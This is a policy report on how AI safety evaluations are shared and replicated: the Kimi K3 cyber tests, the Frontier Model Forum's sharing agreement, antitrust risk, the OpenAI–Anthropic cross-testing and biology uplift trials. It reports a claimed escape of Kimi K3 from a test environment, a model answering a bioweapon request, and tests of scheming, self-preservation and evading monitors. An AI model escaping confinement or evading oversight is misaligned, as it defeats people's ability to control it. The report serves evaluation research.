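Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyberattacks.

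| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench: full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated in the text | 20 on average |
| "The Last Ones": average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones": complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated in the text | 6 and 7 for the best two |

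ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. It has no active defenders, so the single complete attack indicates a danger mainly to small, badly protected networks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

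The assessment attributes everything to "UK AISI / CAISI" without specifying which institute ran which test. Both institutes may have run both tests and compared the results, or one may have run ExploitBench while the other ran the network attack. This omission makes the assessment less useful for replication than the 2024 reports, which at least credited each test to an institute.

Open weights would nonetheless make Kimi K3 a good subject for a second team, because they remove most of the contractual obstacles:

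- A second team needs no access agreement with the developer, and nobody can end its access before it has finished.
- Both teams can load the same files and confirm that they match, which settles the question of the model version.
- The answers come from a model that each team runs itself, so sending the logs to another institute doesn't depend on a developer's duty of secrecy.
- Either team can try to remove the safeguards without asking for a special version.

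Even with an open model, a very large one is expensive to run, the licence can set conditions, and the test may be secret. A dangerous biological finding might also stay restricted for longer if it concerns an open model rather than a closed one. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers would let evaluators share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, but a developer can't fix copies that other people have already downloaded.

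The institutes didn't have these advantages in July because they tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release. They used a hosted version, and they say the hosting set-up limited them to a selection of cyber tests. The AI Security Institute planned to test the model on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out. Moonshot AI later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

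Outsiders soon tested Kimi K3 too. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna cited a researcher's report that the model had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Whether or not the report is accurate, a private researcher could make it without a contract with Moonshot AI or either government.

### Closed models since 2024

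The Kimi K3 assessment also includes joint results on closed American models, for comparison. The institutes tested these models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. The developers' agreements therefore presumably allowed this access and the publication of at least some cyber scores. But the text mostly gives averages for "the most cyber-capable models", and a second team can't check an average without knowing which models it covers.

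Government results can also appear in developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the two institutes' tests but states that the results are "not included in this report". The institutes published their own account 13 days later. More recent safety documents credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, as Transformer noted, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't give readers a second measurement of what the model can do.

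The count of CAISI's evaluations that NIST published in May 2026 doesn't help either, because it came without results.

### The exercises against the six requirements

The table below scores each exercise against the six requirements for replication. It covers only the biology work from the two pre-deployment tests, and only the part of the network's exercises in which more than one team ran a common test. "Not disclosed" means not made public, and the institutes may have exchanged more in private. The rows for open models and public tests are the most complete. The last column is nearly empty because no institute has published a rule on what a team may do if it disagrees with its partner, although the three teams in the pilot did publish their conflicting scores.

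| Exercise | Same model version | Full protocol | Items and scoring rules | Item-level results | Independent second team | Right to report disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biology (2024) | Apparently; matching safeguards not disclosed | Largely for CAISI; UK AISI's not disclosed | Public for CAISI; UK AISI's not disclosed | Not disclosed | No sign of one; the tests were separate | Not disclosed |
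| o1, biology (2024) | Apparently; matching safeguards not disclosed | Largely for CAISI; UK AISI's not disclosed | Mostly public for CAISI; UK AISI's not disclosed | Not disclosed | No sign of one; the tests were separate | Not disclosed |
| Network pilot, GSM8K (2024) | Same model; hosting not disclosed | Yes, shared between teams | Yes | Yes, shared between teams | Yes, three teams, which then debugged together | Not disclosed, but the gap was published |
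| Network, languages (2025) | Same models, slightly different hosting | Yes, same settings | Yes | Yes, for each member's own languages | Partly: Australia and Japan, one language each | Not disclosed |
| Network, agents and cyberattacks (2025) | Apparently; model names withheld | Yes, for the baseline | Yes | Yes, other members read transcripts | Yes, three teams for the baseline | Not disclosed |
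| Kimi K3, cyberattacks (2026) | Not disclosed | Partly | Public for ExploitBench; not disclosed for the network attack | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

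## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Another developer could also serve as the second team. It has the computers, engineers who know how to get the most out of a model, and often some specialists in biology, but it competes with the company whose result it would be checking. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the best-known arrangement for such companies to share information about dangerous capabilities in confidence.

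All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope with the members' technical experts and lawyers. It had also practised sharing less sensitive material, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

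Sharing is voluntary and so far limited to the Forum's members. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called the agreement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The phrase suggests a document separate from the ordinary membership terms. The Forum hasn't published the text, so outsiders don't know what happens to a firm that misuses what it learns.

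The Forum's membership doesn't match the list of developers that work with the US government. xAI has an agreement with CAISI but doesn't belong to the Forum, while Meta is a Forum member that had no agreement with CAISI in June 2026. A warning shared only through the Forum or only through CAISI can therefore fail to reach a major developer.

### Three kinds of information

The Forum's announcement describes what the members may share.

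| Category | The Forum's examples | What a biology team might send |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text written to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (planting bad examples in its training data) | A phrasing that makes a model answer questions it should refuse |
| Threats | Threat actors, attack vectors, technical signs of an attack | Signs that someone is trying to steal a version without safeguards |
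| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and model autonomy | A trial in which beginners did much better with a model |

A biological uplift result belongs in the last category, which covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. A finding that a model gave beginners no help is harder to place, because it reports the absence of such a capability. Other developers would want to see that result too, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is harmless may release it with weak safeguards, and a second team can catch the mistake only if it knows about the result.

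### The nine permitted uses

In its May 2026 brief on information sharing and incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum listed what recipients may do with shared information. The list is the most detailed account of the agreement's terms that the Forum has released, though its wording may differ from the contract's.

| Use | What the recipient may do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers | Safety and security purposes |
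| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development, for example by generating training data | Known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance | Safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Inform evaluations, including benchmarks and red-teaming | Identifying and reducing safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack | Safety and security purposes |
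| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables "independent capability and safety evaluations" | None beyond that purpose |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance | Matters directly related to AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Safety and security purposes |
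| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses | The recipient's own systems |

The entries on model evaluations and safety research matter most for replication. Suppose company A runs a trial in which beginners try to grow a mushroom culture without contaminating it, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. The success rate is 60% with A's unreleased model and 35% with a search engine. A reports this to company B through the Forum.

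The model evaluations entry would let B use the result to plan a similar trial of its own model. B could also write benchmark questions about the step where A's model helped most, or tell its red team to focus on that step. B needs only a summary of the result to do any of this.

It is less clear whether B may use the information to test A's model. The entry on vulnerability assessments mentions only the recipient's own systems, while the entry on model evaluations has no such restriction, so a literal reading would allow it. But if the model is unreleased, A would still have to give B access to it.

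The safety research entry comes closest to describing replication, because it mentions "independent capability and safety evaluations". If "independent" means independent of the model's developer, B could rely on this entry to rerun A's trial. If it means independent of the industry, it refers to evaluators such as UK AISI, but they would need A's information, and the Forum restricts sharing to its members.

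The published terms leave several practical questions undecided:

- Does A have to send its protocol and the result for each participant if B asks for them?
- May B give A's information to a contractor that runs B's laboratory trials?
- May B mention A's result to CAISI while CAISI is testing B's model?
- If B reruns the trial and finds no uplift, may it publish that, or tell anyone besides A?
- How long does B's duty of secrecy last, and does it continue if B leaves the Forum?

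The Forum's reporting tiers for biology don't settle these questions, because they are only recommendations.

Limits on how a recipient may use shared information are also hard to enforce. Suppose A explains how it prompted its model to give better laboratory advice. B can use the technique to test its own model more thoroughly, which the agreement permits. B could also use it to make its product more attractive to paying biologists, which the agreement presumably forbids. The same engineers might do both jobs, and A would have little chance of discovering the forbidden use.

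### The first year, by the Forum's own account

On 16 February 2026 the Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reported that it had put sharing protocols and policies in place and that members had "successfully shared" the information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

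The Forum gives no counts or cases to support these claims, such as how many items the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or which product became safer as a result. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a description of a jailbreak can help people use it. But publishing the number of items in each category would help attackers very little, and it would show whether the members share capability results or mostly jailbreaks.

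The examples suggest that members may mostly be sharing jailbreaks. A vulnerability and a jailbreak collection both belong to the agreement's first category, and none of the examples is a capability result. The covered information that members are said to have shared could include such results, but no public evidence shows that one company has given another a biological finding through the Forum.

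The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either an honest user or an attacker, such as a question about keeping a bacterial culture alive. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and "related evaluation datasets". In February the Forum said it aimed to share more about them later in the year.

The datasets are the most promising item in the update for replication, because two companies using the same questions can compare their scores. But testing how a model handles ambiguous requests mainly measures its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

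Some evidence from outside the Forum shows that members use the channel. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers without permission. The companies suspected Chinese competitors of doing this. OpenAI confirmed its part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

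Distillation is a security problem because the copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. It also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with US officials' estimates. The companies therefore had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. They may not share a biology result as readily, since doing so might only embarrass the company whose result it is.

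### Plans to admit other developers and governments

In February the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also hoped to set up more channels among companies, governments and others where needed, and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. Distributing tools this way could be useful for biology, where evaluators often have good reasons not to post their questions online.

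Three months later the plans had hardly changed. The May brief describes the Forum as "working to expand" the scheme to other frontier developers and exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". In June, Meserole still counted six members and described the government's voluntary channels with developers, including those with CAISI, as separate from the Forum's. The Forum's standing page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed the May brief as its latest news that month. There has been no public sign since then of a seventh signatory or an agreement with a government.

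Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, arguing that this would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. By late September, three Forum members were reportedly planning a new institution. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with a plan for a standards body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's proposed name and reports that it is modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Neither account establishes whether the new body would take over the Forum's information-sharing or only set rules for testing.

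### Why rivals need legal advice before they share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals are supposed to decide separately what to sell, at what price and when. They can break the law without signing anything, because a court may infer an agreement from what they told one another and what they did next.

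A safety finding can easily include commercial information. In the mushroom example, A's message might reveal that A has a strong new model and will hold it back for two months while it builds safeguards. B would then know it doesn't have to hurry. If B delays its release, customers wait longer for both products, and a plaintiff could allege that the companies had reached an understanding.

Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition, but a good motive may not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Companies could probably defend sharing a jailbreak much more easily than agreeing to release powerful models more slowly, because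 sharing a jailbreak lets each company fix its product and keep competing.

The agreement's narrow scope helps reduce the antitrust risk. The categories of information it covers don't include prices, customers or launch dates, and the permitted uses all concern safety and security. Because lawyers define the scope in advance, engineers don't have to judge alone whether a message is legal. By the Forum's own assessment, its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance.

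This caution makes replication harder. To rerun A's trial, B would need details such as the exact model version and the state of its safeguards, which also reveal information about A's product and timetable. A's lawyers would more readily approve a one-paragraph summary, but that is much less useful to B.

The Forum evidently considers the law unsettled. In June 2026, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government.

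Antitrust enforcers have given companies some reason for caution. In a September 2025 conference speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that wherever there is a need for innovation, there is a need for competition. She was talking about AI markets generally, but her concern would apply well to an agreement among rivals to delay their best models.

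### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026) reports that they allege violations of the Sherman Act. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

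They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals.

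The plaintiffs also trace the alleged coordination to July, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That month, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

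The press accounts don't describe the suit as a challenge to the Forum's agreement, and sharing a safety finding is different from agreeing on a pace of development. But if one company tells another that its new model gives dangerous biological advice, and both then postpone releases, a plaintiff could cite the message as the start of an agreement to slow development. Three of the four defendants belong to the Forum, so their lawyers have a reason to review what the companies tell each other about unreleased models.

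Such a suit can harm a defendant even if the defendant does not lose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Antitrust Landscape 2025* (2025) discusses a different set of cases, in which customers accused rivals of colluding through pricing software. It notes that courts dismissed some early and let others proceed to extensive and expensive discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that confidentially told others about a weakness might have to produce the message, although a court can restrict who sees it.

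The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in his essay Amodei called on the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Both positions are easier to defend for some conversations than others, since telling another company about a jailbreak carries much less legal risk than discussing a release date.

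### Does the White House Accord protect the companies?

Eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary promise of internal controls and audits. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that the controls would cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, and that an independent committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports.

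The companies also agreed to meet regularly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan outlet, quotes the accord's text, which says the meetings are to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Those could include a common method for biological tests, but this wording doesn't commit a company to disclose its test results.

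These meetings probably give the companies little legal protection. The quoted passages contain no antitrust waiver, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal system. A president can't repeal the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary document with companies subject to the Act. His Justice Department could choose not to sue over the meetings, but private plaintiffs still could, and those who win can recover three times their damages.

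Official encouragement might still help the companies in court, as evidence that they met openly and for a legitimate purpose, but it wouldn't make them immune from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that government officials' knowledge and tacit approval of oil companies' scheme did not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act.

The accord and the Forum's agreement also cover different sets of companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI belong to both, Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, and Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. If a company raised a confidential finding from the Forum at one of the accord's meetings, it would be disclosing it to Nvidia and xAI, which never accepted the Forum's terms.

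### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

Two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published reports on 27 August. Neither report presents the exercise as done under the Forum's agreement.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company used the other's ordinary developer API and relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

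The two companies had uneven access to each other's models. OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length, but Anthropic couldn't run tests that depended on reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's software best supported.

Anthropic tested for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to get around human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow its operator's instructions over a user's, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, or scheme. Apart from Anthropic's oversight tests, most of the tests measured how models tend to behave, and neither company measured biological uplift.

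Anthropic's misuse tests came closest to covering biology. An AI auditor played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A version of Claude then scored how far each model had cooperated, with a separate score for terrorism and CBRN weapons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 answered one about preparing a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had answered but removed the details from what it published.

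These scores measure willingness to help. They don't show whether the advice was correct, or whether a beginner would do better with it than with a search engine. Bowman and colleagues say they were studying what models might try to do, not how likely they were to succeed. A model that readily gives useless instructions would score badly on such a test but might give no uplift.

Both teams had problems with their set-ups. Anthropic used text-only software it had built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each, and its automatic grader rated Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large sample of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. They deserve credit for checking, because the uncorrected scores had favoured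 their own models.

In this cross-testing exercise, neither company tried to reproduce the other's results, and both said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons. A partial exception was OpenAI's statement that Anthropic's tests had found OpenAI's reasoning models robust in a range of difficult scenarios, which was consistent with OpenAI's own earlier tests. This is some evidence for a broad conclusion, obtained by a different method, but it doesn't confirm any particular score.

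A developer can also cut off a rival's access abruptly. Earlier in August 2025, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools after alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. An OpenAI team that wanted to rerun a test that autumn might have had to negotiate access again.

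Anthropic expects exercises like this to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It considers openly releasing test materials easier to scale, and was already preparing to release several, including SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Open release suits biological tests less well than tests of behaviour in fictional offices, because some biological questions are too sensitive to publish.

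### Both arrangements against the six requirements

| Requirement | Forum agreement | OpenAI–Anthropic exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | No published right to use another member's model | Named public models, with some outside filters relaxed |
| Full protocol | Members may share it; no published duty to do so | Each company used its own and described it in part |
| Items and scoring rules | Datasets on dual-use prompts; no capability test disclosed | Anthropic was releasing some; others stayed internal |
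| Item-level results | No published duty to share them | Public scores and sample conversations; detail of the private exchange not disclosed |
| Independent second team | Possible, since members are separate companies | Yes, but neither team was repeating the other's result |
| Right to report disagreement | Not disclosed | Both published unfavourable findings after showing them to the other company; terms not disclosed |

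A rival has an unusual kind of independence, because it has no reason to protect the first company's product and can gain customers by exposing a fault. But if the two companies test each other, each knows that the other could publish something embarrassing in return, which may tempt both to be gentle. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish awkward findings about each other in 2025, but the models were already on sale. A damaging result about an unreleased model would put more money at stake.

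## Biological uplift trials: what has been shared and repeated

Every test that a second team is known to have repeated ran on computers. A biological uplift trial needs human participants, and the most realistic kind also needs a laboratory. In the largest public trial of this kind, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

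### Why a trial with people is harder to repeat

A second team can ask a model the same 100 questions as often as it likes, but to repeat a trial it has to recruit new participants, because the original ones are no longer beginners after eight weeks in a laboratory. If the new participants know more biology than the first group, success rates may rise with or without AI.

The team also needs a suitable laboratory, safety staff and ethics approval. Active Site needed approval from two boards, one for research on people and one for biological safety. Secrecy complicates ethics approval because participants have to know what they are agreeing to. A team testing an unreleased model might have to tell dozens of strangers something about it and trust them to keep quiet. Participants' chat logs and notebooks are also personal records. If the consent form promised that only the first team would see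 them, an agreement between the developer and the institute isn't enough to allow sending them to a second team.

Such a trial takes longer than developers usually allow. One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the researcher gives for LAB-Bench, the question set CAISI used in 2024. The researcher thinks the main obstacle is finding good staff, especially people who can run daily operations.

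The available models also change during a trial. Four new frontier models appeared while this one was running, and participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in its last few weeks. To repeat the trial exactly, a second team would need the same mid-2025 models from three companies, which may have withdrawn them by then. The comparison group is also hard to reproduce, because Active Site had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. "Internet only" becomes harder to define as AI spreads through ordinary websites.

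### What the Active Site trial found

The trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the team used low-risk materials, and no task used the product of another. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

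A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. Staff then set goals and provided a stocked laboratory, but gave no instructions on how to do the tasks. The scientists assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

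The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The table combines this result with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
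| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of uplift came in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rate was not quite significant at the usual threshold among all 153 participants (p = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). The team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

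Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They also analyzed how far each participant got, and estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

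Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### How large a repeat would have to be

The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so much lower that a second trial of the same size would probably be inconclusive.

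Suppose that 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, and that AI really does raise their chances by a factor of 1.4, to 9.2%. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.092 × 0.908) / (0.092 − 0.066)² ≈ 1,300

With 76 people in each group, a trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the effect. A second team that also found no significant difference would do little to confirm the first result, because it would usually get that answer even if AI helped.

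A trial of cell culture alone would be far more practical. If the true success rates are 55% and 69%, about 160 people in each group would be enough. The drawback is that a beginner who can keep cells alive is still far from being able to make a virus.

The two teams could also combine their data, but they would need more than totals. The analysis of partial progress uses the furthest step each participant reached, so a second team that knew only that four people had succeeded in one group and five in the other couldn't repeat the analysis or add its own participants to it. Even the number of steps is unclear to outsiders. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divided the tasks differently.

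### Who paid, who took part and what is public

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The three companies whose models participants used all support the Forum, so the industry partly funded a test of its own products. Hong and colleagues write that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board, whose members included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. There is no sign that the board held anything back. But the main result was reassuring for the developers, so the trial doesn't show how the board would have handled an alarming one.

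Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the study's design and operations. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. The methods section describes this set-up but not the terms behind it, such as whether the companies could read participants' conversations or comment on the draft. A second team could therefore request the same set-up without knowing what terms it would have to accept.

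Active Site preregistered the trial before participants began. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group. It also changed some rules, including the amount that counted as success in virus production, which it cut to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little material to reach it. The team made this change after the trial ended but before it unblinded the data, which reduces the risk that it chose a convenient threshold. A second team using the original figure might record fewer successes from equally skilled people.

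| Material | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Paper, preregistration appendix and analysis plan | Anyone |
| Code for the analysis and for assigning participants to groups | Anyone |
| Participant-level results | Not listed in the data-availability statement, though the public code comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses |
| Participants' conversations with the models | SecureBio and RAND have analysed them; terms of access not disclosed |
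| The same models without classifiers | Only with each developer's cooperation |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research organisation, published their analysis of the conversations in November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Many people had assumed that beginners fail because text can't teach manual skills. If wrong advice was also holding them back, a model that gives better advice could produce a larger effect with users who are no more skilled. The post's opening graphic shows a 2026 model recommending the right materials where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

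This was a re-analysis of the first trial's data, with no new participants. The analysts were not complete outsiders, since both organisations had helped with the trial and one of the post's four authors, Jon Sanders, appears in the paper's acknowledgements. The re-analysis is still the best public example of anyone sharing detailed records from a biological uplift trial with another team.

### What developers and UK AISI have reported

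In most trials run by developers, participants write something, such as a plan or a laboratory protocol, and experts grade it. OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in 2024. Anthropic has reported trials in several system cards, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Meta mentions a trial with beginners on its model page for Llama 4.

| Trial | Participants | Reported result | What a second team could obtain |
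|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant | The published account, but not the research-only model with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level experts | 1.97 times the internet-only score on a virology task | The system card's account; any special version only from Anthropic |
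| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 with the internet only | The system card's account; any special version only from Anthropic |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Beginners | No figures | The model itself, which anyone can download, but no result to compare with |

Comparing Anthropic's 1.97 with Active Site's 1.4 doesn't show that AI helps experts more than beginners, because Anthropic's figure is a ratio of marks for written work and Active Site's is a ratio of success rates in the lab. A plan can get twice as many marks and still contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. The best plans in the Mythos Preview trial scored well, but the graders didn't consider any of them fully workable.

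Outsiders also can't check how the graders awarded those marks. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, raise the same problem with another Anthropic trial, described in the Claude 4 report, which measured help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. They think such tests could be very informative but warn that their value may be limited if third parties can't examine the method.

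Trials done on computers with established question sets are easier to repeat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background worked on written and multiple-choice tasks for two months, and 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. On one virology test, beginners with AI scored only 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism. The beginners evidently failed to get much of what the models could provide. A second team that tested only the models on the question set would miss this and could greatly overestimate the uplift.

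UK AISI has published much less about its own laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and Anthropic's work among the few earlier studies of hands-on work, and describe these studies as small pilots, short, or both. The report's best-known biological finding is that models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, which is a result about the models' own abilities rather than a measure of uplift.

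UK AISI's chemical and biological team shares findings "directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments", according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). This statement is clearer than anything in the published summary of the 2024 US–UK memorandum, and it shows that at least some biological findings reach other governments. But the institute doesn't say whether the United States is among those allies, or whether allies also receive protocols or each participant's results.

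### Who should receive which details

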